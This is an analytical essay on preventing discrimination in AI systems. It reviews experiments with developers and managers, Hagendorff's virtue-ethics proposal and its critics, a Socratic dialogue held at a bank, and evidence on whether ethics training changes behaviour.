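Before the second case in one study, some participants read a Fortune op-ed chosen to represent the view that nobody can fully remove bias from AI and that companies should avoid the technology. Others read a Harvard Business Review op-ed, which argued that a biased algorithm may still be better than biased people. The Fortune piece lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a manager from the middle of the group to the 39th percentile. The Harvard Business Review piece raised them by 0.19, though this estimate is less certain.

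The comparison with the existing process had a bigger effect than either op-ed. Managers who saw it were 0.65 standard deviations more favourable to the AI than those who did not. This suggests that managers respond to evidence about which process treats people more equally.

Readers of the Fortune piece also expected more lawsuits, and they remained less willing to adopt the AI even when the company promised six months of engineering work on the problem. Cowgill and colleagues point out that a company that returns to human decisions may reduce its legal risk without reducing discrimination, because human judgements are harder to audit. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, were also biased. But the managers made quick decisions about imaginary companies, whereas Amsterdam's alderman had live test results and had to answer to a city council.

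The second study tested whether mathematics makes an argument about ethics more persuasive. Some participants read a sociologist's report in ordinary prose, and others read a physicist's report that made the same arguments with added equations. The equations lowered yes-or-no recommendations by 0.21 standard deviations when the report opposed the AI, but made almost no difference when it supported the AI. The effect on managers who rated the AI on a scale was also negligible, so the evidence is mixed. It does suggest some caution about fairness reports whose formulas impress readers without adding information.

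### Warnings and toolkits during the work

More recent trials have tested giving developers help while they build a model. For *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024), Harrison, Bryson and colleagues paid 51 data scientists to build a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. The artificial data reflected past discrimination: 60% of white applicants were approved, but only 13% of black applicants. The researchers' software, Retrograde, could warn participants about race and gender in the data, possible proxies, missing entries, and differences in the model's performance between groups.

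They assigned 17 people at random to each of three conditions.

| When warnings appeared | Used race or gender in the final model | Used ZIP code | Deleted rows with missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the work | 5 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Only near the end | 11 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Never | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

Early warnings seem to have made participants much less likely to use race or gender. The same warnings had little effect near the end, when participants had already made most of their decisions. Some used the traits despite knowing this was a problem. One participant said that basing decisions on race and sex "can't be exactly fair", but submitted a model that used race.

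Income was often missing for women whose loans had been approved, so deleting rows with missing data removed many of these women from the data used to build the model. Deleting such rows looks like routine cleaning, and a general instruction to be fair would probably not have alerted anyone to the problem, but a warning about the actual data could have.

The groups were so small that Harrison and colleagues decided against statistical comparisons and warned readers not to generalise from the proportions. The warnings also worked best on the most obvious problem, while ZIP codes, which can act as a proxy for race, were about as common in the models of people who saw early warnings as in those of people who saw none.

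In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a story with a tool. Twelve data scientists, each with at least five years' experience, first built a model without help, and none checked it for bias. For a second model, a random half read a short passage about unfair lending to women and minorities, or a similar text for a different task. The others used Aequitas, a free toolkit that calculates fairness measures.

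| | Story, before / after | Toolkit, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible steps taken, out of 12 | 2.8 / 5.7 | 3.7 / 8.2 |
| People who checked for bias, out of 6 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 6 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates between groups (1 means equal) | 2.05 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 1.18 |

The story made people do more, which gives some support to the idea that cases can influence developers. But the improvement in their models' fairness was not statistically significant, and with six people the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The toolkit clearly improved fairness by the chosen measure, though it took more mental effort. Neither the story nor the toolkit reduced accuracy.

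Everyone first built the model without help, so practice could explain part of both improvements. Dong and colleagues also switched off the programming environment's AI features, so their results may not apply to developers who let an assistant write much of their code.

The false discovery rate is also the measure Amsterdam rejected. A data scientist who brought the ratio close to 1 could still have left large gaps in other measures.

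## Hagendorff's proposal to cultivate virtues in developers

Some data scientists in the loan experiment used race in their models even though they knew this was a problem, so a clearer principle would probably not have stopped them. Thilo Hagendorff, who had already compared 22 AI guidelines, thinks AI ethics has neglected this kind of failure. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) argued that organisations should work on developers' character instead of writing ever more detailed principles.

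Hagendorff's proposal helps explain why a developer who believes in fairness may still release an unfair model. It is much less helpful for deciding what counts as fair, and even a virtuous developer may lack the authority to stop a release.

### Virtue ethics from Aristotle to Vallor

Virtue ethics is a family of ethical theories that start from good character rather than rules or consequences. Its main Western source is Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. For Aristotle, a virtue is a stable disposition to feel and act well, often lying between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. People acquire virtues through practice, much as builders learn by building. Virtue also depends on motive, so a cashier who returns extra change only because she fears getting caught does not yet have the virtue of honesty.

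A virtuous person also needs practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and judge what to do. Suppose two pupils hand in their homework late, one because he forgot and the other because she was looking after a sick parent. A teacher with practical wisdom finds out that she was looking after her parent and sees that this matters. Kristjánsson (2024), in *Aristotelian Practical Wisdom (Phronesis) as the Key to Professional Ethics in Teaching*, describes this ability as excellence in ethical decision-making and builds an account of teachers' ethics around it.

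The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied these ideas to technology in her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*. She argued that fixed rules soon go out of date because people can't foresee where new technologies will lead, so they need dispositions that help them deal with unfamiliar situations. Drawing on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, she listed 12 "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, humility, justice, courage, care and wisdom. According to *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, she holds that the ethical quality of AI depends on the character and practical wisdom of the people who design, deploy and govern it.

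Vallor later examined a difficulty for this approach in *Virtues in the digital age* (2023). Liberals want digital practices to let people shape their own characters, whereas communitarians want those practices to sustain a harmonious shared life. A company that tries to improve its employees' characters would have to take some position on this disagreement.

### Hagendorff's six virtues

Hagendorff started from the principles that surveys of AI guidelines had found. For each one, he asked which character trait would motivate developers to build technology that meets it. He concluded that four basic virtues cover all of the principles.

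| Basic virtue | Main principles it should support | What a developer with this virtue tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness, non-discrimination, diversity | Avoids prejudice and favouritism, and works to reduce bias |
| Honesty | Transparency, explainability | Discloses where data came from and admits mistakes |
| Responsibility | Accountability, legality, accuracy | Feels answerable for the result, even in a large team |
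| Care | Safety, privacy, well-being | Considers what other people need and tries not to harm them |

Hagendorff complains that AI ethics has treated justice mainly as a mathematical problem. A just developer would also ask whether it is fair to use AI for a particular purpose at all, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did with Smart Check.

He adds two second-order virtues that help people act on the basic four. Prudence, his term for practical wisdom, includes recognising one's own biases. Fortitude is the will to stick to moral ideals under pressure.

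In his 2020 preprint, Hagendorff presents his proposal as "a different approach" and claims that virtues can be more effective than rules at putting ethics into practice. In his 2022 article, he instead describes virtues as a complement to principles. The later position is easier to defend, because he derived the virtues from the principles, but this also means that the virtues share some of the principles' weaknesses. He acknowledges in the article that his list probably reflects a Western perspective, since most of the guidelines come from rich countries.

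### Why people don't act on their values

Hagendorff relies heavily on research into bounded ethicality, the psychological and situational limits that keep people from acting on their values. He argues that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. If so, a developer who knows the company's principles well may use them mainly to justify what she already intended to do.

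| Obstacle | How it could affect a developer | Virtue that should counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, intuitive thinking | She approves a model because its overall accuracy looks good | Prudence |
| Implicit bias | A stereotyped result doesn't surprise her, so she doesn't check it | Prudence |
| In-group favouritism | She worries more about errors that affect people like her | Prudence |
| Self-serving bias | She blames the data supplier for failures but takes credit for successes | Prudence |
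| Value-action gap | She believes in careful testing but accepts a rushed test | Prudence |
| Moral disengagement | She decides that the customer is responsible for any harm | Prudence |
| Situational pressure | A deadline or bonus crowds out her concern | Fortitude |
| Peer influence | Nobody else on the team checks for bias, so she stops checking | Fortitude |
| Authority | Her manager tells her to release the model, so she does | Fortitude |

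Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews with people who build anti-trafficking systems include a likely case of moral disengagement. L, a technology developer, told them that ethics was a matter for whoever applies a technology, because its creator never knows how people will use it. This is partly true, but a developer who chooses the data and categories has already limited what users can do with the system.

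Some of the psychological evidence behind the list is weaker than Hagendorff suggests. For example, he cites research on whether people behave less ethically once they have used up their self-control. In 2016, 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the basic finding that using self-control leaves people with less of it, and they found almost no effect. He also treats the ACM experiment as showing that codes make no difference, although it could have missed a modest effect. But other parts of the list don't depend on any one experiment. For instance, the practitioners in the company studies often described how fairness lost priority because of deadlines and managers.

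### Measures for people and organisations

Hagendorff proposes that individual developers learn about the six virtues and about practical ways to deal with ethical problems. He also proposes that they come to feel they can influence the outcome, commit publicly to acting on their values, and discuss real decisions and invented scenarios with colleagues. For organisations, he recommends managers who set a good example, a caring work culture, less stress and time pressure, openness to outside criticism, and more women on staff.

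He bases the last recommendation on studies in which women tolerated unethical behaviour less than men did. Those studies may be a good reason to expect more objections inside a company, but they don't imply that its software would be less biased, and the experiment with 400 engineers found no evidence that women wrote less biased code.

Hagendorff is wary of simple rewards and punishments. He cites a study of Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Developers may also resent ethics rules for restricting their freedom, so he suggests adapting the rules to a team's existing routines and announcing them well in advance. For example, a team might agree in January that from July it will test every model for bias before releasing it.

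These warnings are sensible, but Hagendorff goes too far when he concludes that programmes built on rewards and sanctions are "very likely to fail". The meta-analysis that he and Mittelstadt both cite found that codes have an effect when organisations enforce them. How parents respond to a fine they can easily afford is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a rule that blocks a product's release.

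Other writers also combine individual virtue with institutional measures. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) asks engineers to cultivate honesty, humility and prudence, but it also recommends ethics boards and continuing education. In *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, Gavornik and Podroužek report growing calls to cultivate practical wisdom without abandoning principles, but note a lack of empirical evaluations of such efforts.

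### A hiring model a week before launch

Suppose a developer tests a hiring model a week before its launch and gets the following results.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 160 | 130 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 80 | 30 |
| Share of qualified applicants missed | 20% | 35% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 24% | 32% |

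If a developer's company has a principle like Microsoft's, that AI systems should treat all people fairly, she can cite it when she reports that the model misses qualified women more often than qualified men. Her manager should then give her some kind of answer. But she can't tell from the principle whether a gap of 15 percentage points is bad enough to delay the launch.

If she is just, the gap will bother her even though the women concerned will probably never find out about it. She may also look into how the company decided who was qualified. If she is honest, she will report the gap along with its uncertainty (with these numbers, the true gap could be from about 6 to 24 points), and she won't keep trying other measures just to find one that the model passes. If she is responsible, she won't assume that the legal team or the customer will catch the problem. If she is caring, she may suggest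 that recruiters review the rejected applications until she has corrected the model.

Prudence matters most when she starts to find reasons to stay quiet. She might tell herself that human recruiters are biased too. Hagendorff lists such comparisons among the techniques of moral disengagement, but this one may also be a good argument, since Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. To find out, she could ask whether anyone has measured how many qualified women the recruiters miss. Once she has decided, she may need fortitude to ask for a delay that nobody else on the team wants.

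None of these virtues determines which fairness measure she should use. The model selects 24% of the men and 32% of the women, a ratio of 0.75, which would count as evidence of adverse impact on men under the four-fifths rule. If she improves the model until it finds 80% of the qualified women and changes nothing else, it will select 38% of all the women, and the ratio will fall to 0.63. Even if she and a colleague are equally honest and caring, and neither is prejudiced, he could object that this change makes the model less fair.

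They might also disagree about the launch. A delay would leave the decisions to recruiters, who may miss even more qualified women, while a launch could spread the model's errors to every employer that buys it. Better evidence would help them decide, but they may not be able to get it within a week, and their manager will probably make the decision anyway.

### Whether "justice" is clearer than "fairness"

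The example suggests that Hagendorff has replaced one abstract word with another. Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees a just distribution follows merit, but that supporters of democracy, oligarchy and aristocracy mean different things by merit. Employers have much the same dispute when they disagree about whether to make allowances for unequal schooling.

Care is just as open to interpretation. Two of the people Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed, E and K, clearly cared about victims but disagreed about privacy. E put investigations ahead of it, whereas K thought a system became much riskier when it moved from general patterns to identifying individuals, and accepted that protecting people's rights would limit what investigators could do.

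Defenders of virtue ethics reply that nobody should expect a virtue to work like a rule. In *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues (2021) argue that general rules conflict and that moral views vary across cultures, so people need practical wisdom to judge each case in its context. One of the anti-trafficking projects may illustrate this. A team was building a screening tool for workers who might be victims of exploitation, and front-line staff wanted it to store photographs to help them tell apart workers with similar names. The team weighed the benefit against the risk to the workers and decided not to store the photographs. A general guideline would probably not have covered this request.

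This is a good reply to anyone who wants a principle to produce decisions automatically, but a rejected job applicant cannot inspect a developer's practical wisdom. If the company has written down its fairness measure and how large a gap it accepts, she or a regulator can at least challenge them. In the 2022 article, Hagendorff asks who would have moral authority over developers trained in his virtues. He replies that he took the virtues from a wide debate and not from his own preferences. This defends his list but not the decisions a developer makes with it.

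### Whether people have stable characters

Some philosophers, known as situationists, doubt that training could produce the kind of character Hagendorff wants. They cite experiments in which small changes in people's circumstances strongly affected their behavior. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no character traits in the ordinary sense. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepted that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but doubted that many have broad ones, such as honesty in general.

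In one of the best-known experiments, 40 theology students on their way to give a talk each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Half of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. A developer with a week until launch is under much the same time pressure as the students who were late.

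In the 2022 article, Hagendorff replies that situationism is compatible with virtue ethics, because fortitude is the virtue of resisting situational pressure. He thinks fortitude can explain why some people refused to continue in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. But a single refusal doesn't establish a stable trait, and the experiments did not test whether the same people would resist pressure in other situations.

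Another reply is that Aristotle never thought virtue was common, so it is no surprise that most people fail such tests. This may defend the theory, but it also suggests that a company would struggle to instil virtue in thousands of developers through training.

A statistical reply is more helpful. Suppose the correlation between how honestly people behave in one situation and in another is only 0.2. If researchers average each person's behaviour over k situations, the correlation between two such averages is:

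k × 0.2 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.2)

For 20 situations, this comes to 0.83. A trait that barely predicts any single decision can therefore predict a person's general pattern of behaviour quite well. So a company may benefit from conscientious developers over hundreds of small choices about data and testing, but it shouldn't rely on any one developer to speak up the week before a launch.

The experiment with theology students also suggests giving people more time, which is easier than changing their character. If the company schedules its bias test two months before launch, a developer needs much less fortitude to report a bad result. Hagendorff's recommendation to reduce time pressure follows the same reasoning and doesn't depend on whether stable virtues exist.

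### What one developer can change

Mittelstadt objects to relying on character for a different reason. He considers it unacceptable that the people an AI system affects must depend on developers' personal convictions to protect their vital interests. Developers who put the public before their company often suffer serious personal consequences, and he argues that treating ethical failures as individual ones draws attention away from organisations and their business models. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) similarly wants ethicists to stop treating the individual as the centre of moral deliberation and agency.

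Interviews with developers offer some support for both sides. For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) asked 40 people from several continents how they dealt with ethical questions. Most could name specific ethical issues in their field, and 27 had been unsure of the right thing to do at least once in the previous five years. When asked where they had looked or would look for help, 15 mentioned colleagues, 11 mentioned managers, nine said there was nowhere to go, and none mentioned an ethics code. Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers want to act well but lack the necessary ethical skill, and recommend making practical ethics part of every computer science course.

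But four of the developers had known what was right and been unable to do it. One recalled that, as a deadline approached, the discussion turned to how to "make this look good on paper and still release it on time". Three of the four left their team or company over the issue. If conscientious people tend to leave, a company that ignores their concerns will gradually lose the employees most likely to raise new ones.

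Another developer had worked on a model that set credit limits for people with no credit history, and noticed that it set much lower limits for women than for men. The developer told their boss, who replied, "Ah, it is what it is." The developer had already spoken up, so more virtue would have achieved little without a manager willing to act.

The interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics, so they were probably more concerned about it than most developers, yet even they had trouble getting anything changed.

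Hagendorff can fairly reply that he counts managers among the people who need these virtues, and that he aims many of his measures at organisations. In the 2022 article he adds that it would be wrong to blame individual developers for every ethical problem with AI, and that trustworthy AI also needs binding law. Brian Boyd similarly calls virtuous computer scientists "necessary but insufficient" in *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (The New Atlantis, 2026), because they need companies that welcome their judgement.

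In a paper whose abstract appears in McGill University's *New Publication* (2025), Jocelyn Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel argue that AI ethics should put the design of institutions before the values of individual practitioners. They also want binding laws, both to motivate companies and to help settle what abstract principles mean. Their approach seems better suited to preventing discrimination than Hagendorff's, because it addresses the dispute over what is fair as well as developers' lack of power. But institutions still depend on individuals. A rule that blocks the release of biased models won't work if the person who runs the test hides the result.

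### Discrimination without a bad motive

A focus on character may also suggest that discrimination comes mainly from bad people, but neither Facebook's skewed job adverts nor Amsterdam's biased model seems to have involved a bad motive. Hagendorff writes that a just person will "automatically" be motivated to help build systems that don't discriminate. Even if this is true, a motivated developer whose data reflect prejudice or are incomplete may still build a model that discriminates.

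Hagendorff accepts in the 2022 article that some harms have many causes and can't be explained by anyone's lack of virtue. His best reply is that virtues affect how people respond to discrimination they didn't intend. A just and responsible developer should be more likely to test for it, read up on methods for correcting it and keep checking after the launch. But she also needs suitable data and the technical skill to use it. Aristotle distinguished skill in making things from practical wisdom, and a developer who has only practical wisdom may know she should look for bias and still not find it.

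## What ethics training has been shown to change

Hagendorff wants organisations to train developers in six virtues. This training would help prevent discrimination only if it changes what people do. Many universities now teach ethics to computer science students, and researchers have looked for Hagendorff's virtues in a structured discussion among staff at a Dutch bank.

Most evaluations find that people leave such training more interested in ethics and more confident about it. Some evidence, mainly from finance, suggests that training can also improve conduct at work. But none of these evaluations measured whether trained developers build systems that discriminate less.

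### A Socratic dialogue at a Dutch bank

A modern Socratic dialogue is a structured discussion in which a group examines a moral dilemma that one member has faced. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, studied one in a bank department that monitors transactions for signs of fraud and terrorism. Seven employees volunteered: four data scientists, two legal specialists and an expert on compliance and ethics. An outside facilitator led a single five-phase session of about two and a half hours.

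1. The group settled on a question that facts and law alone could not answer: "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?"
2. The participants described situations in which they had not known what to do, and voted for one to examine. They then questioned the person who had been there until they found the moment when the conflict was sharpest. The facilitator cut short anyone who offered opinions or advice.
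3. They imagined themselves in that moment and described what they would feel, think and do.
4. They gave their judgements, which the researchers later condensed into short rules.
5. They looked for the value at the heart of the case, and arrived at a duty to protect human dignity.

The group chose a story from a legal specialist who used to work in general banking. A customer with an Arabic surname, who had donated to an Islamic foundation, called because the bank had frozen her account. Bank procedure required the employee to tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer her immediately to the fraud and anti-terrorism department. The employee found her explanation plausible and consulted a manager, but the instruction stayed the same. The employee later learned that the customer had done nothing wrong.

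One of the data scientists would have sympathised with the customer in this story but not felt so bad about transferring her, because it made sense to investigate. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect her from it.

The participants also disagreed about what justice and care required. Some thought automation could make decisions fairer because machines assess people more consistently than staff do. But participants wanted customers to have a chance to be heard, which a uniform procedure may not allow. A legal specialist thought machines were poor judges of criminality because they lack empathy, while a data scientist wondered whether it might be good to minimise empathy except in doubtful cases. Caring about the customer could conflict with caring about the victims of fraud and terrorism.

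Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue helped participants develop practical wisdom, because they had to explain their views and consider other people's. They also think it strengthened fortitude by encouraging people to disagree openly. They accept that dialogue can't remove bad incentives or differences in power, and that it takes time and a skilled facilitator.

### What the bank study can show

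Wilders and colleagues had no control group and did not measure participants' virtues before or after the session. They also did not follow up on how participants behaved at work or examine the bank's models. They fairly describe the case as mainly an illustration of the method, but their conclusion that participants developed courage goes considerably further. A person who disagrees with colleagues when a facilitator invites it may still give in to a manager.

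The researchers identified the virtues after the session from a note-taker's minutes, using Hagendorff's list as a guide. The participants had not named them during the session. Another reader might have found different virtues in the same minutes, or seen only a good discussion.

The story also shows how little training can achieve when an employee has no discretion. The legal specialist had already noticed that something was wrong, felt uneasy and asked a manager, so more practical wisdom would not have unfrozen the account.

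The data scientist who had lost confidence in the system may have made the most useful contribution by asking, "How often is something really wrong in these cases?" This is close to asking for the false discovery rate, which Amsterdam calculated for its welfare model. The bank could compare this rate for customers with Arabic surnames to the rate for everyone else. The dialogue could help reduce discrimination if it led someone to make that comparison, but it might change nothing for customers if it led only to agreement about human dignity.

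One way to judge the evidence on training is therefore to ask how close each outcome comes to discrimination itself.

| Outcome, from furthest to closest | What it would look like at the bank | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and confidence | A data scientist believes that wrongful freezes matter and feels able to discuss them | Computer science courses |
| Spotting a problem | She notices that the system might affect Muslim customers more | Computer science and business courses |
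| Choices in vignettes | She says she would delay a biased model at an imaginary bank | Business courses and the ACM code experiment |
| Choices at work | She compares the groups and reports the result | Mainly finance |
| Bias in a deployed system | The gap in wrongful freezes between groups shrinks | None of the training evaluations described below |

Improvement at one level does not guarantee improvement at the next. The data scientist may care about wrongful freezes but never think to compare their rates across surnames, or may report a large gap to a manager who ignores it.

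### Interest and confidence among computer science students

Two Harvard professors launched the best-known programme, Embedded EthiCS, in 2017. Philosophers teach short ethics modules within ordinary computer science courses rather than in a separate ethics course. Basl, Creel and colleagues, who include members of the Harvard team, report in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (2025) that the programme started with four modules by a single graduate student and now typically runs in 24 courses a year. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the introductory course is too large for full-group discussions, so it includes short ethics explainers instead.

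The programme's growth is not evidence that it works. Lattman's article in Harvard's student newspaper, *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, reported that few students took the programme seriously and many considered it "funny-bad". Harvard began surveying its students in spring 2024 but does not seem to have published the results.

In early 2021, students in one University of Toronto programming course took two modules on contact tracing during the pandemic. They had to argue for an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or of someone who cared most about privacy. Somerset's resulting study, *Notes on*, gives figures for 217 of these students and 624 students in a different course without the modules. Six questions, with a maximum total score of 42, measured their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The average rose from 28.1 to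 32.4 among students who took the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the others.

Assuming a seven-point scale, students who took the modules improved by about 0.65 points per question more than the comparison group, a fairly large effect for two modules. But the researchers did not assign students to the courses at random, and the groups differed. For example, women made up 24% of the students who took the modules and 38% of the comparison group. The groups' similar starting scores make this less worrying, though the students who took the modules may still have been more receptive to the teaching.

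A later Toronto study suggested that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence, according to a summary in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*.

In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues evaluated modules taught at Northeastern University in autumn 2021. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before and after the modules, which lasted at most two class sessions. They obtained usable surveys from 189 of 416 students. Students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. One statement, about the past, served as a check because the modules should not have affected students' answers to it.

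| Statement, in brief | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to work with experts from other disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
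| Check: before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computer science or a related field | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

Students became somewhat more aware that design involves values, and less inclined to equate law with morality. Their answers on whether designers should consider moral implications changed by a statistically significant amount, but no more than their answers to the check question. Most students already agreed strongly that designers should do this, so the modules had little room to increase agreement. The study also had no control group, so other lessons during the semester may have contributed to the changes.

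After the modules, students tended to agree that they were better at noticing ethical issues (4.13 out of 5) and more motivated to address them (4.03). They did not agree that the modules had made them better programmers (2.58), so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. But these ratings depend on how well students can judge their own progress.

Ethics training can make people more confident without making them more competent. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* cites evidence that research ethics courses sometimes leave people overconfident in their ability to handle problems. A developer who overestimates her ability to spot bias may be less likely to test for it.

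### Spotting problems and reasoning about them

Some evaluations have tried to measure ethical skill more directly. In *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025) evaluated a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. The course is particularly relevant to discrimination because students built a model to predict from job interview data whether someone would be hired. In a project on detecting depression from speech, they also tried methods for reducing bias.

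The 33 students who completed both surveys showed no significant change in attitudes, but a study this small could easily have missed a modest change. Their essays about cases such as selecting employees became slightly deeper, with the average score rising from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of this increase came from the ethics teaching rather than from learning more about machine learning or answering the same questions twice.

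In *Psychological Measurement Of Technology Ethics Education Using The REGAIN Empirical Framework*, Foster-Hanson (2025) found that students who had completed a technology ethics course were more aware of potential harms and reported stronger intentions to seek diverse perspectives than a comparison group did. Foster-Hanson cautions that the data can't establish that the course caused these differences. Students who already worry about harm may be more likely to take such a course.

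Business schools have evaluated their ethics teaching for longer. In *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009) combined studies of 25 programmes and found minimal effects overall, though the effects varied widely by outcome. According to a summary by SIOP, a society of organisational psychologists, the programmes had a medium to large effect on moral reasoning but only a small one on awareness of ethical issues. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to prevent discrimination, because a test of moral reasoning usually presents the dilemma, whereas Amsterdam's team had to realise for itself that parents were a group worth checking.

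Later reviews are somewhat more positive. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know (2017)* found that focused workshops for professionals were especially effective in business, but also found considerable problems with many of the outcome measures. Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues report in *How Do We Know What Works?* that recent meta-analyses found benefits from ethics training overall, but that results varied a lot between programmes. Findings are similar in science and engineering, where *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* describes most effects as "modest at best" but notes signs of improvement.

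The teaching method seems to matter too. *The effect and comparison of training in ethical decision-making* reports a trial that randomly assigned 66 nurses to group discussions, lectures or no training. Discussion improved scores on a test of moral reasoning more than lectures did, which gives some indirect support to the bank's approach. The size of the benefit is doubtful, though. The paper gives an odds ratio of 13 with a confidence interval of 3.2 to 16.0, but the ratio should lie near the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, which is about 7.

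Even medicine, which has long taught ethics, has relatively few evaluations of that teaching. In *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) searched for studies up to June 2019 and found 26 that either measured results before and after the teaching or compared people who had received it with people who had not.

Better reasoning also may not help a developer choose a fairness measure. In a Northeastern module on data mining, students tried to design a fair hiring procedure in an online game, then discussed whether anyone had satisfied two accounts of fairness, one about how the procedure treated applicants and the other about the pattern of outcomes. The exercise prepares students well to discover that the usual measures conflict. But Basl and colleagues report that many computer scientists would like a procedure for choosing a measure and can see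 why none is forthcoming. Training might still help a developer choose more carefully and explain the choice better.

### Conduct at work

Professional ethicists study ethics for far longer than developers typically do, so their behaviour is one test of whether studying ethics makes people act better. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found in 2009 that ethics books were more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. In 2014 he and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on behaviour such as voting, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers, and found that the ethicists did not behave noticeably better.

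Their results on eating meat show the gap between judgement and action. About 60% of the ethicists thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the other professors, a difference that could be due to chance.

These studies are a good reason not to assume that someone who reasons well about fairness will act fairly. They don't prove that teaching ethics has no effect, because ethicists chose their profession and might have behaved worse without studying ethics. Much of their work also concerns theoretical questions with little bearing on everyday conduct.

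A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students, by discussion section, to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed the same in the second. However, students can decide on their own what to buy for lunch, while a developer who wants to delay a release usually needs a manager to agree.

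Evidence from workplaces is scarce. Waples and colleagues found no benefit for behaviour, but SIOP notes that only two of the studies measured it. At Toronto, researchers asked students who had moved on to work placements whether the ethics modules had helped them. The results suggest that modules can help students recognise and deal with ethical issues at work, though the evidence is partly self-reported.

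The intervention in *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* did not have the intended effect, and tended somewhat to make researchers rationalise these practices. This is a slight reason to doubt Hagendorff's proposal, since he expects training to help people resist rationalisation.

The best evidence comes from the exam for American investment advisers, which in 2010 began to devote less space to rules and ethics and more to technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those whose exam had covered more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. According to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019), the study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial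 representatives. Kowaleski said there that such research is rare partly because it is hard to observe both people's training and their later behaviour.

The training seemed to change advisers' sense of acceptable conduct as well as their knowledge of particular rules. Those who had passed the version of the exam with more ethics were more likely to leave employers hit by scandals, and their departures predicted further scandals. Some of the developers interviewed by Griffin, Green and Welie had likewise left teams or companies over ethical issues. Training may therefore make individuals behave better without improving the firms they leave.

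Developers may benefit less than advisers from similar training. A developer can release a discriminatory model without realising it, or use a measure that makes it look fair, whereas an adviser who steals from a client knows it is wrong, as does everyone else. The exam also covered both ethics and rules, so the study can't separate their effects. Its results may support teaching developers discrimination law more than training their characters.

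### Bias in the systems people build

None of the training evaluations from computer science, business, medicine or finance measured bias in a deployed AI system. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which engineers and data scientists built models as an exercise. In the experiment with 400 engineers, technical guidance reduced bias only among those who understood it. In the much smaller experiment that compared a story to a fairness toolkit, only the toolkit produced a statistically significant improvement in fairness.

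Those results suggest that developers need technical help as well as motivation. But the exercises did not test a sustained programme of ethics training, involved no manager who could overrule the participants, and ended before anyone used the models on real people.

Students in the Colorado course built models, including one for hiring, but the evaluation relied on surveys and essays. The teachers could easily have measured the bias in those models too, to learn whether the students who wrote deeper essays also built fairer models.

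### How to test whether training reduces discrimination

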